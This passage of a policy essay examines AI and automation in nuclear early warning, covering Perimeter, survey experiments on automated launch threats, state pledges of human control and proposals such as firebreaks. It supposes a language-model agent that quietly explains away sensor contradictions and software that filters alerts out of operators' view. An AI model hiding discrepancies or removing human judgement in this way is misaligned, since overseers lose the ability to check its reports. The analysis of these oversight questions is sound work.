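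Davidovic gives a reason to doubt that an officer who approves a machine's report would still be judging the alert. She examines language-model agents, which could combine data from many battlefield sensors. Such an agent decides which sensors to consult, when it has enough evidence and how to settle contradictions. If a radar detects a vehicle moving at 45 miles an hour and a camera detects one moving at 38, the agent may infer that they are the same vehicle. By the time a person sees the result, the agent has done most of the interpreting.

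In June 1980, the contradictions revealed the fault. An agent instructed to produce one consistent picture might have explained them away, although Davidovic notes that an agent could also recognise a discrepancy as important. Officers have little basis for refusing an alert unless the system shows them which contradictions it has resolved.

### Mercy, obedience and panic

Stadelmann and colleagues want to preserve the human capacity for mercy. In nuclear warning, an officer who believes an attack is real shows mercy by refusing to help retaliate because killing millions of people would no longer save anyone. Petrov, by contrast, reported a malfunction because he doubted the attack.

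A designer can at least partly imitate Petrov's kind of restraint with a high decision threshold. Nuclear-armed governments are unlikely to program mercy, because they want their enemies to expect retaliation. If no person can refuse, the possibility of mercy disappears. Anyone who thinks retaliation after a lost war would be pointless killing should count this as a serious loss. The gain for deterrence is probably small, since an enemy would be reckless to attack in the hope that some officer would refuse.

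The nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons, also works through people who feel bound by it or fear the consequences of breaking it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Delegating Destruction* that computers do not take into account whether using a nuclear weapon would be irrational or have severe consequences unless somebody programs them to. Language models pick up some reluctance from their training, but in the simulated crises it varied with the model, the wording and the deadline.

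People's reluctance varies too. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes a survey experiment on British members of parliament and British and American government employees. Participants became significantly more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a country without nuclear weapons when they learned that the public favoured one. Public anger might make leaders act on weaker evidence, though the experiment doesn't show that it would make an officer misread a rocket plume. Armed forces also train people to obey, and people under stress can misread a clear display, as the petty officer on the Vincennes did.

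Machines avoid some of these failings. Torges says that autonomous systems don't tire or freeze, which matters in a job of long, quiet shifts and then a few terrifying minutes. They can also be more consistent, as Goldberg's models of psychologists were. But a consistent machine also repeats its mistakes, and an enemy who learned what triggers them could trigger them deliberately.

A machine could even refuse alerts, for instance by blocking any that rest on a single type of sensor. Torges expects leaders to welcome protection against hackers, which preserves their control, but to resist checks on their own orders, which limit it. If so, governments that automate will probably build in a substitute for the crew's protection against sabotage, but not for its power to contradict its superiors.

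### Threats that nobody can call off

Some strategists see a benefit in removing the power to refuse. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The usual comparison is with two drivers heading straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage, because only the other driver can still swerve. Handing the launch decision to a machine would make a nuclear threat easier to believe in the same way, because no person could then back down.

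The closest historical example is Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, which may still exist in some form. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it worked like this once somebody had activated it:

1. Sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked.
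3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

A person still had to launch the missiles, and Perimeter responded to explosions, not to an alert. Perimeter may have made false alarms less dangerous, because a leader who trusted it to guarantee retaliation had less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning.

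Schwartz and Horowitz tested a much more dangerous use of automation. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, people decide whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the automatic system was on.

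They then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support a NATO attack. The researchers ran the experiment three times.

| | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the British public | About 1,060 members of the British public | 117 members of parliament |
| Design | Each read one version | Each read one version, with milder wording | Each read both, in random order |
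| Did automation make the threat more believable? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No: about 39% expected nuclear use either way |
| Did it make people readier to back down? | Yes: strong opposition to attacking rose from 11% to 20% | Not significantly | Yes: support for attacking fell by about 9 points |
| Did it make them expect more accidents? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No |

The milder wording left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The threat stayed more believable even without this sentence, so the result for the public is fairly solid.

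The result for members of parliament is less certain. Automation was supposed to make them back down by making the threat more believable, but they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates, or that an automated threat gave them a better excuse for backing down, but the experiment tested neither explanation. The members also read both versions, so they could see what the researchers were comparing.

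A government would first have to convince others that its system existed and was switched on. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges that a state is unlikely to share its source code and has an incentive to bluff. The paper also describes the effects as modest and says NATO countries should not build such systems.

Even if the advantage is real, the country making the threat must accept the risk that a false alarm will start a nuclear war. In the scenario, this could happen if Russian radar mistook a flock of birds for strike aircraft. The public expected more accidents with automation, and that fear may be part of why the threat works. Better software would make the threat safer, but people would still be unable to reject an alert they didn't believe.

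AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate launch to a machine, and that AI instead makes people more likely to start a war, for example through arms races and miscalculation. Leaders dislike giving up control, so most governments do seem likely to keep the launch decision with people. That makes the interpretation of alerts more important, because a leader who keeps the decision can still lose the chance to hear from anyone who doubts the warning.

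### What governments have promised

Seven nuclear-armed states have promised human control, but their promises differ in scope. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the wording. Some promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover "informing" that decision, which would naturally include judging whether an alert is real.

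| State | What people are to control | Does this cover interpreting alerts? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Informing and executing" the President's decisions (2026) | Yes, on a natural reading |
| Britain and France | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (2022) | Yes, if rating an alert counts as critical |
| Pakistan | Decisions on nuclear use; it also endorsed a 2024 summit document with the "informing" wording | Only through the summit document |
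| China | The decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States); weapons systems and "ultimate responsibility" (2025) | Not explicitly |
| Russia | Human judgement is to play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field (2026) | Unclear |
| India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons (2026) | Not explicitly |
| Israel and North Korea | No comparable commitment in the list | No |

Russia's statement is recent. When Schwartz and Horowitz published their experiments in January 2026, they wrote that Russia had made no such pledge.

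The joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 is the most prominent commitment to human control over the decision to launch, and Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call it a valuable first step. But the statement would still allow software to interpret every alert, as long as a person decided whether to launch. An American law for fiscal year 2025 has a similar gap, because the principle it protects requires human action in carrying out the President's decisions but does not mention the warning that leads to them.

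The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a "human in the loop" concerns an operator who selects targets and authorises attacks on them. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* explains that in practice the phrase has historically meant a person who would also "verify and analyze the information" from the command systems and deal with technical problems.

Even the broader promises are vague, since Su and colleagues found that no state had fully explained which actions count as critical to informing a decision. This matters for the US Space Force's filter, where software alone removes some tracks, so operators never see them. Either the American promise does not apply to that step, or the filter comes close to breaking the promise.

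The commitments also do not cover discretion. A government could require its crews to forward every rating the software produces and still say that a human was involved. An officer in Perimeter's bunker could satisfy a promise of human control over launch even if all the officer's information about the attack came from the machine.

### Proposals for giving the promises force

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews. These are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems might contribute to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote its proposal, argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

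Such a review could look at the steps the promises leave out and find out where software already filters or summarises alerts, who can overrule it, and how often crews have done so. An inventory alone would be a large job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* counts more than 200 components in the American command system, and simpler forms of AI are already used in areas such as early-warning sensors. Repeating the review would help catch changes introduced by software updates. But each government would be examining itself, probably in secret, so a review might make its own system safer without reassuring anyone else.

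Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. One firebreak could prevent an alert from reaching the top-level conference as "high confidence" until a crew had rated it. Software would then protect the crew's role instead of replacing it. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project with two American partners to develop specific policies of this kind and test them in tabletop exercises.

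Schwartz and Horowitz favour a legally binding ban on automated launch. They concede that checking compliance might be impossible, but think a public commitment would give states more to lose by cheating. A ban would address their Estonian scenario, but it would not help a president who still made the launch decision and whose only evidence of an attack came from a machine.

A rule for alerts would have to guarantee a crew access to the original sensor data and the authority to contradict the software, but it need not let the crew hold an alert back. The alert could go up the chain at once with the software's rating and the crew's attached, as Podvig thinks may have happened with the gravest Soviet alarms. A mistaken crew could not then keep warning of a real attack from reaching leaders, and leaders would know if the crew had looked at the evidence and disagreed with the software. However,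 more false alarms would reach leaders, and the crew's disagreement would help only if leaders were willing to listen to it.
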